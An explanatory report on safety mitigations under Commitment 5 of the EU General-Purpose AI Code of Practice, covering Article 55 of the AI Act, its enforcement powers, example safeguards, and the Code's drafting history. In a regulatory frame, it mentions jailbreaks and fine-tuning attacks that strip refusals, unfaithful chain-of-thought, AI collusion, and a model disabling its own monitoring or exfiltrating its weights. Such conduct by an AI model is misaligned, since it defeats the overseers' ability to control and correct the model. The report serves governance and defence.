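# Safety mitigations under Commitment 5 of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

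## What is the Code of Practice, and how does Commitment 5 relate to Article 55 of the AI Act?

Under Commitment 5 of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers of the most advanced AI models promise to build in enough protection to keep those models' large-scale risks acceptable. Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published it on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Code is voluntary, but Commitment 5 is based on a legal duty in Article 55 of the Act that binds these developers whether or not they have signed the Code.

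### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The "provider" is the company or body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Every provider has duties on documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds heavier duties for providers of models "with systemic risk".

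The Act defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities at or beyond the level of the leading models. It must also significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale among the companies and people who use the model. Even a serious harm therefore falls outside the definition if any small model could cause it just as well.

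Since capabilities are hard to measure, the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* (GPAI means general-purpose AI).

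In a statement accompanying the GPAI Code of Practice's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the chapter's drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. If the Commission does neither, Commitment 5 could apply to companies its drafters did not expect it to cover.

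The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory of the chapter must assess, whatever others it identifies:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model helps someone make or use such weapons;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model makes serious attacks on computer systems easier;
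- harmful manipulation, where a model distorts people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

### The chapters and the signatories

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53 of the Act. The Safety and Security chapter, which contains Commitment 5, applies only to the small group of providers covered by Article 55.

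The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories of the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow, Writer, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. If the drafters' figure of 5 to 15 providers is roughly right, many of these companies have no model to which Commitment 5 applies.

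Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It is therefore bound by Commitment 5 in the same way as the full signatories, but has to show its compliance on transparency and copyright some other way. Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are also not on the list of signatories.

### The four duties in Article 55

The first paragraph of Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains four duties. Under point (a), a provider must evaluate its model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Point (b) requires the provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources, whether they come from the model's development, release or use. Point (c) requires the provider to track and document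 serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under point (d), the provider must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

The chapter's commitments line up with these duties fairly well.

| Duty in Article 55(1) | Commitments that serve it |
|---|---|
| (a) Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | 3 (risk analysis), mainly its measure on model evaluations |
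| (b) Assess and mitigate systemic risks | For assessing: 1 (the Framework), 2 (risk identification), 3 (risk analysis) and 4 (risk acceptance). For mitigating: 5 (safety mitigations) |
| (c) Track and report serious incidents | 9 (incident reporting) |
| (d) Ensure adequate cybersecurity | 6 (security mitigations) |

The remaining commitments (7, 8 and 10) cover reports to the AI Office, responsibility inside the company and record-keeping, and support all four duties.

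Commitment 5 corresponds to the word "mitigate" in point (b). Commitment 6 fits less neatly into the table. Its wording repeats point (d) almost exactly, but a stolen model can also cause a systemic risk, so protecting against theft helps to meet point (b) as well. In practice, Commitment 5 covers what a model does and what people use it for, while Commitment 6 covers who can get hold of it without permission.

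The Act also does not make clear how Article 55 applies before a model is released. Point (b) covers risks from development, and signatories accept Commitment 5 "along the entire model lifecycle", which in the Code includes the period before release. Yet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. One way to reconcile the two is to read the duty as applying only to models that reach the market, but covering their development too. On that reading, a model that was never placed on the market would fall outside Article 55, however dangerous it was.

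The chapter applies to models, not to the finished products that use them. In the Code's recitals (its introductory statements of principle), however, signatories also recognise that mitigation should take account of the software a model may foreseeably be built into. This matters because some protections, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers, are outside the model.

### "Mitigate" and "acceptable"

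Point (b) of Article 55(1) does not set a level at which a risk is low enough for a provider to stop mitigating it. Article 55 requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art and cybersecurity to be adequate, but it attaches no such standard to "mitigate". A provider that has cut a risk by a tenth has mitigated it in the ordinary sense of the word. Article 56, on codes of practice, comes closest to a standard by calling for measures proportionate to the risks, but it does not specify how much mitigation is proportionate.

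Under the Code, safety mitigations must make the systemic risks "acceptable", and Commitment 4 allows a signatory to develop, release or use a model only if the risks are acceptable. Article 55 contains no such condition, so the voluntary Code is stricter than the Act in this respect.

Commitment 5 is looser in another respect, because the signatory decides what "acceptable" means. It writes its own acceptance criteria into its Framework, the standing document on how it manages systemic risk, and applies them to its own model. It must justify the criteria, leave a margin for error, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the Framework. But two companies could set different limits on acceptable risk from biological weapons and both comply with Commitment 5. Whether both would also satisfy Article 55 depends on how much legal weight the Code carries.

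### What signing does in law

Article 55(2) lets a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the four duties until a harmonised standard exists. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one gains "the presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must treat it as compliant, to the extent that the standard covers the duties, unless they can show otherwise. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard, such as Meta, must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

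Signing the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, although commentators often write that it does. Article 55(2) reserves that presumption for harmonised standards and uses weaker wording for codes, which providers "may rely on" as evidence. EU legislators confirmed this reading in July 2026, when they amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under recital 41 of that regulation, codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital is not binding in itself, but this one explains the legislators' own text and agrees with what Article 55(2) already provided.

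The Commission can find that a signatory has not mitigated its risks enough for Article 55 even if it has kept every commitment in the Code. Conversely, the Commission can fine a company for infringing the Act but not for breaking the Code as such. A signatory that neglects Commitment 5 loses its main evidence that it complies with Article 55(1)(b), but the Commission would still have to establish the infringement.

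The benefits of signing are mostly practical. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would have with other methods of proving compliance. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Companies cannot yet rely on a harmonised standard instead of the Code, because nobody has published one for Article 55. The further standards that the 2026 amendments order the Commission to request are for high-risk AI systems, which a different part of the Act covers.

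The amendments to the EU AI Act left Article 55 unchanged and rewrote paragraph 6 of Article 56. Under the original paragraph, the AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states sit, assessed whether a code was adequate. The Commission could separately approve a code by an implementing act, a binding legal measure, and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The General-Purpose AI Code passed the adequacy assessment on 1 August 2025. Under the new paragraph, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. It can no longer approve a code by implementing act.

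Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code of practice, as does the parallel sentence in the European Commission's *Article 53*, its online text of that article as amended. Recital 41 explains that a code "assessed as adequate" is enough, but it cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2). Article 54(2) covers providers' authorised representatives, not codes, so the drafters almost certainly meant 55(2). No one is likely to win a case because of this error, but it means the Code's standing under Article 55 depends on a sensible reading of the text rather than on a correct citation.

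### Dates, powers and fines

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce it began only on 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office could engage with providers only informally. Under Article 111(3), providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Code's drafters gave as examples of the most advanced models in July 2025, but not the leading models of late 2026.

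The July 2026 amendments did not change these dates. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* advises companies that the amendments do not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

The Commission has three main powers over providers. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model, either because the documents are not enough to judge compliance or because it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can bring in independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, this access can include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission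 can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Otherwise, the provider could watch the test and adjust, and an evaluation of its safety mitigations would be of little use.

The third power is to request measures. Christoph summarises it as including the power to make a provider comply with its obligations, but the text is narrower for safety mitigations. In the European Commission's *Article 93*, the general power to request compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55. The Commission can request mitigation measures only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level.

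The same article sets no such condition for the harsher step of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, only the general requirement that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A provider can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can then make them binding. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to block a release as an interim measure, on a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

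Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the figure for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The European Commission's *Article 101* applies the same maximum to refusing information or access, ignoring a requested measure and infringing the Act itself, which includes failing to mitigate systemic risks under Article 55. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or refusing access, but *Article 101* has no such tier. Before fining a provider, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice of the EU can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

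## What must a signatory do under Commitment 5?

Commitment 5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is one sentence with a single measure under it. Signatories commit to "appropriate safety mitigations along the entire model lifecycle" that make the systemic risks from a model acceptable. Measure 5.1 adds that the mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and must take account of how the provider releases and distributes the model, and it lists eight examples. The text is short because other parts of the Safety and Security chapter, mainly the glossary, Commitment 4 and the appendix on model evaluations, explain most of what these phrases mean.

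### The standard

The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A signatory can meet that test with best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best available. The state of the art is the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. According to a recital, appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, so copying what other companies do may not be enough. The exception is when a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

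Measure 5.1 is less demanding than some other measures. The text of the measures on model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation sets a standard of "at least state-of-the-art", whereas Measure 5.1 requires only that safety mitigations be "appropriate". A signatory that uses best practice rather than the state of the art does not obviously break Measure 5.1, but it must record why it chose that method and show the record to the AI Office on request.

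The word "necessary" also limits what a signatory must do. Another recital favours targeted methods, such as those that reduce the risk of biological weapons without unduly reducing a model's value for medical research.

A company that runs a new model internally for months before releasing it needs mitigations during those months too, because the "entire model lifecycle" begins before release and the glossary's definition of "use" covers the signatory's own use of its model. A signatory must also protect more than the version on sale, because "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including those with few or no mitigations, such as the "helpful-only" versions that companies keep for testing.

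Measure 5.1 calls for mitigations that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust" under adversarial pressure. The glossary makes whatever follows "including" a minimum requirement, so a mitigation must be sufficiently robust to count as appropriate. The measure's two examples of adversarial pressure are jailbreaking, where someone writes prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse, and fine-tuning attacks, where someone trains the model further until it stops refusing. A filter that stops ordinary users but fails against a common jailbreak is therefore not an appropriate mitigation on its own.

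The Code does not specify how robust a mitigation must be to count as "sufficiently" robust. Commitment 5 describes no specific attacker, unlike Commitment 6, which requires signatories to protect against, among others, a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. However, the appendix on evaluations requires testers to be at least as skilled as the misusers in the signatory's own risk scenarios. They must also test a mitigation more thoroughly when the case for release depends more heavily on it, and consider how likely it is to become less effective later.

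The release strategy matters because a provider that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, ban users and fix weaknesses, while one that publishes the weights gives up most of that control. Many providers also offer more than one kind of access. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that evaluations of biological risk have concentrated on standard public access, with less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give vetted users special access. Under Measure 5.1, a signatory should be able to show that its mitigations are appropriate for those users too.

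### The eight examples

Only the standard is binding. Measure 5.1 introduces its list with the words "Examples of safety mitigations are" and joins the items with "and/or". Other lists in the chapter have more force. Signatories must take the listed methods of post-market monitoring into account, and under Commitment 6 they must implement the listed security mitigations or find alternatives that achieve the same objectives. Under Commitment 8, on responsibility within the company, the Code presumes that a signatory complies if it follows a set list of arrangements. Measure 5.1 contains no such presumption, so a signatory could adopt all eight examples and still fail to comply, or comply with only two.

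The Code does not assign the examples to stages and links few of them to particular risks, but a reader can infer both from how the methods work.

| Example | When it acts | Main risks it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Filtering and cleaning training data | Before training | Misuse, or loss of control, depending on what the provider removes |
| 2. Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | During use | Misuse for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation |
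| 3. Changing the model's behaviour | After the main training, usually before release | Misuse and loss of control |
| 4. Staging access | At release and afterwards | Misuse, and risks that testing missed |
| 5. Tools for other actors | Mostly after release | Depends on the tool |
| 6. Quantitative safety guarantees | Design and testing | Any risk that can be stated precisely, especially loss of control |
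| 7. Safe ecosystems of AI agents | During use, where agents interact | Loss of control and cyber offence |
| 8. Other emerging mitigations | Training and use | Mainly loss of control |

Data filtering shapes what a model learns. A provider can remove dangerous knowledge, such as detailed instructions for handling pathogens, but the Code's example concerns behaviour, namely data that could teach a model to produce "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces". A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and it is unfaithful if it does not reflect how the model reached the answer.

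Input and output filters are usually separate programs that check what users send and what the model returns. Monitoring can also reveal patterns over time, such as a user who splits a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. The provider changes the behaviour of the model itself by training it to refuse certain requests or, in the Code's words, to "provide unhelpful responses".

Staged access limits who can use a model at first. The Code suggests restricting the API (the interface through which other software uses the model) to vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, and holding back the weights "initially". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the main reason for this, which is that a developer that has released a model in stages or through an API has more options if misuse or unexpected harm occurs.

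The Code does not illustrate its fifth example, tools for other actors. One such tool might be a ready-made filter for companies that build products on the model. These tools matter because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues, a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone has connected the model to particular tools in a particular setting. Tools for other actors reduce risk only if those actors use them.

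Quantitative guarantees are the most demanding item on the list. A provider would have to show, with high assurance, something like an upper limit on the probability that the model behaves in a specified way. Ordinary testing can show only that the behaviour did not appear in the tests.

The seventh example concerns AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Code suggests special communication protocols, tools for monitoring incidents and ways to identify the model behind an agent. Elsewhere it lists collusion and poor coordination between AI systems as possible sources of systemic risk. One provider can do little about these alone, since its agents may interact with those of other companies.

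The last item allows for new methods, such as making chain-of-thought reasoning transparent and defending against a model's ability to subvert its other mitigations. Robustness against outside attackers would not be enough for the second, because the threat comes from the model itself.

### The loop with Commitment 4

Whether the mitigations are good enough depends on the signatory's acceptance criteria under Commitment 4, so the two commitments work together as a loop:

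1. The signatory sets acceptance criteria for each systemic risk in its Framework and justifies them.
2. It identifies and analyses the risks from the model.
3. It compares the results with the criteria, leaving a safety margin.
4. If a risk is not acceptable, it adds safety or security mitigations and assesses the model again, starting with the identification of risks.
5. It proceeds with development, release or use only once each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

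The signatory must go through the full process at least before it places a model on the market. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon stop being acceptable. This can mean withholding the model, restricting access to it or recalling it, as necessary.

For the four systemic risks that the Code names, the criteria must include measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The safety margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of what it can do, and that people get around the mitigations. The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk, but the Code sets no minimum and does not require a number. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no quantified margin in Google DeepMind's framework.

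Capability tiers alone cannot show whether a mitigation has worked. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes inherent risk, before mitigations, from residual risk, after them. A filter reduces residual risk but leaves the model's capabilities unchanged. To address this, the Code lets signatories add risk estimates to their tiers and requires the Framework to describe, at a high level, the mitigations each tier would call for. GovAI recommends that providers go further and link each threshold to named responses.

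A signatory can loosen the criteria it set in advance by revising its Framework, as long as it explains the change in a changelog and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. Setting criteria in advance therefore offers somewhat less protection than CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests. CSET considers this step critical because signatories then cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. Nobody has to approve the result before release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no established mechanism exists for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk.

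### An invented example

The Code sets no numbers, so this example uses a hypothetical provider and invented figures. The provider measures how often people succeed at a harmful test task with the model's help. It sets its limit at 40% and subtracts a safety margin of 10 percentage points, so the success rate must not exceed 30%.

Without safeguards, the success rate is 60%. The provider trains the model to refuse and adds an output filter, which lowers the rate to 5% in ordinary use. But skilled testers who attack the safeguards succeed 35% of the time. The model fails because the mitigations have to be robust under attack, so the 35% rate is the one that counts. That rate is below the original limit of 40%, but it falls within the margin kept in case real attackers do better than the testers.

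The provider then builds a better filter, and the rate under attack drops from 35% to 18%. The model passes if the new assessment reveals no other unacceptable risk. If someone later publishes a jailbreak that pushes the rate above 30%, the justification for releasing the model is no longer valid. The provider must then update its Model Report and repeat the full process.

If the provider releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter, which is a separate program, and can remove the refusals by training the model further. The success rate then returns towards 60%, twice the provider's own limit.

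Filtering the training data could change this outcome. If the provider had removed the relevant material before training, the model might have scored only 20% even without safeguards, and a downloader could not raise that score by removing filters or refusals. An attacker could still try to teach the model the missing material, so the provider would have to test for that and allow for it in its margin.

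Commitment 5 does not prohibit open-weight models, and its suggestion that providers hold weights back "initially" allows for later release. But the assessment before release is much more important for these models, because a provider can withdraw a model from its own website but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The Code also lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a source of systemic risk. In practice, the provider has to show that the risk is acceptable even after a capable attacker has removed every safeguard that can be removed.

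### Does an acceptable model need mitigations?

A model that scored 20% without safeguards would already be below the invented provider's 30% ceiling. If its other risks were also acceptable, it is unclear whether Commitment 5 would require any mitigations.

Measure 1.2, which sets out the full process, suggests that signatories need not implement mitigations if they have determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It requires mitigations "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are not determined to be acceptable", and Measure 4.2 contains the same condition. Commitment 5 omits this condition. Signatories commit to implementing appropriate mitigations, and Measure 5.1 states that they "will implement" them. The recital on the state of the art also points towards a stricter reading. It allows a less advanced method where that method can conclusively rule out the risk,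 which is much harder than showing that the risk is acceptable.

*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report by the Commission's digital policy department (DG CNECT), provides a method for settling such questions, although it applies the method to Commitment 8. The method is to consider the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose, along with general principles such as proportionality.

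This method favours the conditional reading of Commitment 5. The ordinary meaning leaves the question open, because an "appropriate" mitigation must be necessary, and none may be necessary if the risk is already acceptable. The surrounding text is clearer, since two measures make mitigation conditional. The commitment's purpose is to ensure that risk is acceptable, not to add safeguards for their own sake. The recital still matters, mainly as a reason for caution about the evidence. A signatory that wants to do without mitigations should have strong grounds for calling the risk acceptable.

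This exception would probably help few providers. The risk would have to be acceptable with the safety margin included, and likely to remain so. A provider also could not rely on tests of a model that already refuses harmful requests, because the risk would be acceptable partly because of the refusals, and the provider would have to keep them.

A signatory that relies on the exception should explain this in its Framework. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interprets Measure 1.1 as requiring the Framework to describe how the signatory will comply with Commitments 2 to 6. The Signatory Taskforce could agree on a common reading. The AI Office chairs the Taskforce, and the European Commission describes it as a forum for applying the Code coherently.

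### What the Model Report must disclose

Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must describe every safety mitigation the signatory has implemented, how the mitigations meet Measure 5.1, and their limitations. One limitation the Code gives as an example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances of that behaviour harder to detect. The report must also compare the systemic risks when mitigations are in place with the risks when the model is "fully elicited", meaning after testers have tried to bring out everything it can do. In the invented example, the AI Office would therefore see both the 60% and the 18%.

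Other measures require the signatory to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, give details of its safety margin, name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and describe how it decided to proceed. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers take positions on what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. This is only partly true of signatories, who must give reasons for accepting the risk and keep track of their key decisions in case the AI Office asks. But the Code does not require them to list the alternatives they rejected, and without those it is hard to tell how much a result depended on a particular choice.

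A signatory normally gives the AI Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report in the meantime. The interim report must contain the justification for release and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the description of mitigations under Measure 7.3. The AI Office could therefore have to wait three weeks after a launch for a full account of the safeguards.

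Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can remove details that would help people get around the safeguards.

### The boundary with Commitment 6

Commitment 6 exempts a model if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, probably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The commitment also stops applying to a model once its provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

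Commitment 5 has neither limit. If a covered model is weaker than a freely available one, its provider may be able to relax protection against theft, but must still keep the risks from the model's use acceptable. The Code also reduces some duties on outside testing and publication for "similarly safe or safer models", but not the duties on safety mitigations.

A provider could still create something like the exemption through its own acceptance criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Google DeepMind's framework, under which the company considers the capabilities and mitigations of other publicly available models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. This has some logic, since a model adds little danger if a stronger one is already available to everyone. But if every company compares itself with the others, the total risk can keep rising while each new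 model appears to add almost none. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares this to boiling a frog. The Code does not expressly rule out such comparisons, but a signatory that uses them must justify how its criteria keep the overall systemic risk acceptable.

Commitments 5 and 6 nearly overlap where the model itself is the threat. The Code counts AI models among possible "insider threats", so Commitment 6 covers preventing a model from copying its own weights out of the company. Preventing it from disabling the software that monitors its behaviour falls under Commitment 5. The same test environment may have to prevent both, and the provider would then need to account for it under both commitments.

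## How did the text change during drafting?

The provision on safety mitigations went through three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 before it became Commitment 5 in July 2025. Its list of examples grew from three to eight. In the last round the drafters removed the requirement that mitigations be state-of-the-art and a duty to keep reducing risks that were already acceptable. They also added a requirement that mitigations be robust, which was in no earlier version of the provision.

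### The drafters and the consultation

The AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and these experts prepared the drafts, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Working Group 3 covered technical risk mitigation, including what became Commitment 5. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar as vice-chairs. The other groups covered risk assessment (chaired by Matthias Samwald), governance within companies (chaired by Marietje Schaake), and transparency and copyright.

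An initial consultation, which closed in September 2024, drew 427 submissions. The opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports a further 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), about 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops.

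Participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the second came out three weeks after comments closed. The chairs warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not yet reached them. The drafters finished the code almost ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May 2025.

In June 2025 LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained to the European Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest in the drafting. They claimed that the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns, as Table.Media reported in *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

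### From three examples to eight

| Version | Provision | Standard | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Measure 12, Sub-Measure 12.1 | Proportional to the risk; keep risk below an "intolerable level" and describe how to minimise it beyond that | Three, which mitigations "could entail" |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Commitment 11, Measures 11.1 and 11.2 | Proportional and state-of-the-art; reduce risk to acceptable levels | Six, which signatories "are encouraged to consider" |
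| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Commitment II.6, Measures II.6.1 to II.6.3 | Proportionate and state-of-the-art; reduce risk to acceptable levels, and further "as appropriate" | Seven, introduced by "such as" |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | Commitment 5, Measure 5.1 | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust; ensure that risk is acceptable | Eight, labelled as examples |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) mainly required each signatory to set out in its Framework which safety and security mitigations it would use at each level of severity, and to say where no suitable mitigation existed yet. It gave three broad examples of mitigations: changes to a model's behaviour, safeguards around the model, and safety tools for other actors.

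The first draft also allowed a signatory to specify in its Framework that a cost-benefit analysis would let it continue with a release it would otherwise have had to stop. The corresponding measure in the second draft did not mention cost-benefit analysis and required appropriate mitigations, followed by any risk assessment needed to show that they had worked.

The second draft split safety from security and added three examples: filtering training data, restricting a model to vetted users, and quantitative safety guarantees. Some respondents had wanted more detail on which mitigations the Code required. The chairs offered a list but declined to make it compulsory, because the field had few solutions "that are known to work" and a fixed set might become outdated or even counterproductive. They preferred to judge mitigations by their outcomes, and the final text keeps that approach.

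The second draft also encouraged signatories to consider any benefits lost through mitigation. The third draft's Commitment II.6 omits this sentence, but the final text's recital on targeted methods makes a similar point.

Under the third draft's firmer wording, signatories "shall, as necessary" implement mitigations such as those on the list, although the chairs still described the new entries as optional. The seventh example on the list covered infrastructure for AI agents, including a reputation system. A new measure on serious incidents required signatories to respond with stronger or additional mitigations. The chairs removed a requirement to define those responses in advance after feedback about the complexity of real incidents.

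### The dropped indicators

The first two drafts had a three-level structure, with key performance indicators (KPIs) at the bottom to show whether a signatory was keeping its promises. The second draft proposed some numerical KPIs. For example, signatories would aim to have at least three forms of monitoring after release for 75% of the risks in the highest tiers. The security target was to protect 100% of copies of unreleased model weights.

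Commitment 11, which covered safety mitigations in the earlier draft, had no key performance indicators (KPIs). The chairs explained that a missing KPI reflected a lack of time, not a final decision, but they dropped all KPIs from the next draft. They said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead and told stakeholders not to expect KPIs in the final Code. As a result, no draft set a numerical target for safety mitigations.

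Indicators like these probably would not have helped much. A useful indicator would have had to measure performance under attack, but most of the numerical ones measured coverage, such as how many risks a company monitors or how many copies it protects. A company could have scored 100% on a similar indicator for safety mitigations while all its filters failed against a common jailbreak.

### The third draft and the final text compared

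| Clause | Third draft, Commitment II.6 | Final text, Commitment 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of mitigation | "Technical safety mitigations" | "Safety mitigations" |
| Period | The entire model lifecycle | The same |
| Effort | Proportionate to the systemic risk | Appropriate |
| Quality | State-of-the-art | Appropriate |
| Goal | Acceptable levels, then further reduction as appropriate | Acceptable risk |
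| Priority | Unacceptable risks in particular | No equivalent |
| Attackers | No requirement | Sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure |
| Release strategy | No general requirement | Signatories must take it into account |
| Serious incidents | Stronger or additional mitigations (Measure II.6.3) | Moved to Measure 1.2, "as appropriate" |

Removing "state-of-the-art" changed less than it might seem, because the third draft had already qualified the term heavily. State-of-the-art mitigations did not always have to reduce every risk "to the greatest extent". The term also remains in the glossary and in a recital, though a recital is weaker than a commitment. Still, a signatory that used an older method would have broken the third draft's Measure II.6.2 but does not obviously break Measure 5.1.

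"Proportionate" also remains in a recital, and part of its meaning remains in the glossary. In all three drafts, the chairs explained that a proportionate measure had to be suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome for what it achieved. The final glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary but leaves out the condition about burden. A signatory that objects that a mitigation is too burdensome would therefore have to rely on the recital.

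Removing the duty to "further reduce systemic risk as appropriate" weakened the text, and no recital preserves that duty. In the earlier hypothetical example, a provider set a ceiling of 30% for the success rate under attack and lowered the rate to 18%. Suppose a cheap additional filter would cut it to 10%. The third draft would have required the provider to consider adding the filter, but Commitment 5 lets it stop at 18% if its other risks are also acceptable.

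This deletion also supports the reading that the duty to mitigate ends once a model's risks are acceptable, because the drafters removed words that required reducing risks below that level. But drafting history is weaker evidence than the wording of the final text.

The final text is stricter on robustness than the third draft, which only required signatories to consider how robust their mitigations were when analysing risks. Measure 5.1 now requires the mitigations to be sufficiently robust.

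Staged release, by contrast, went from a separate measure to one option among the eight examples under Measure 5.1. In the third draft, Measure II.5.3 required signatories to use "best efforts" to proceed in stages where necessary, and it listed six practices. The fourth example under Measure 5.1 keeps three of them: vetting users, widening access gradually and holding back the weights at first. It omits logging use, setting criteria for moving to the next stage and keeping the ability to restrict access.

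The changes to the other examples mostly reflect concern about the model's own behaviour. The final list extends data filtering to data that could teach a model unfaithful reasoning, and adds defences against a model that subverts its own safeguards. For AI agents, the drafters replaced the reputation system with ways to identify models.

### What industry and civil society wanted

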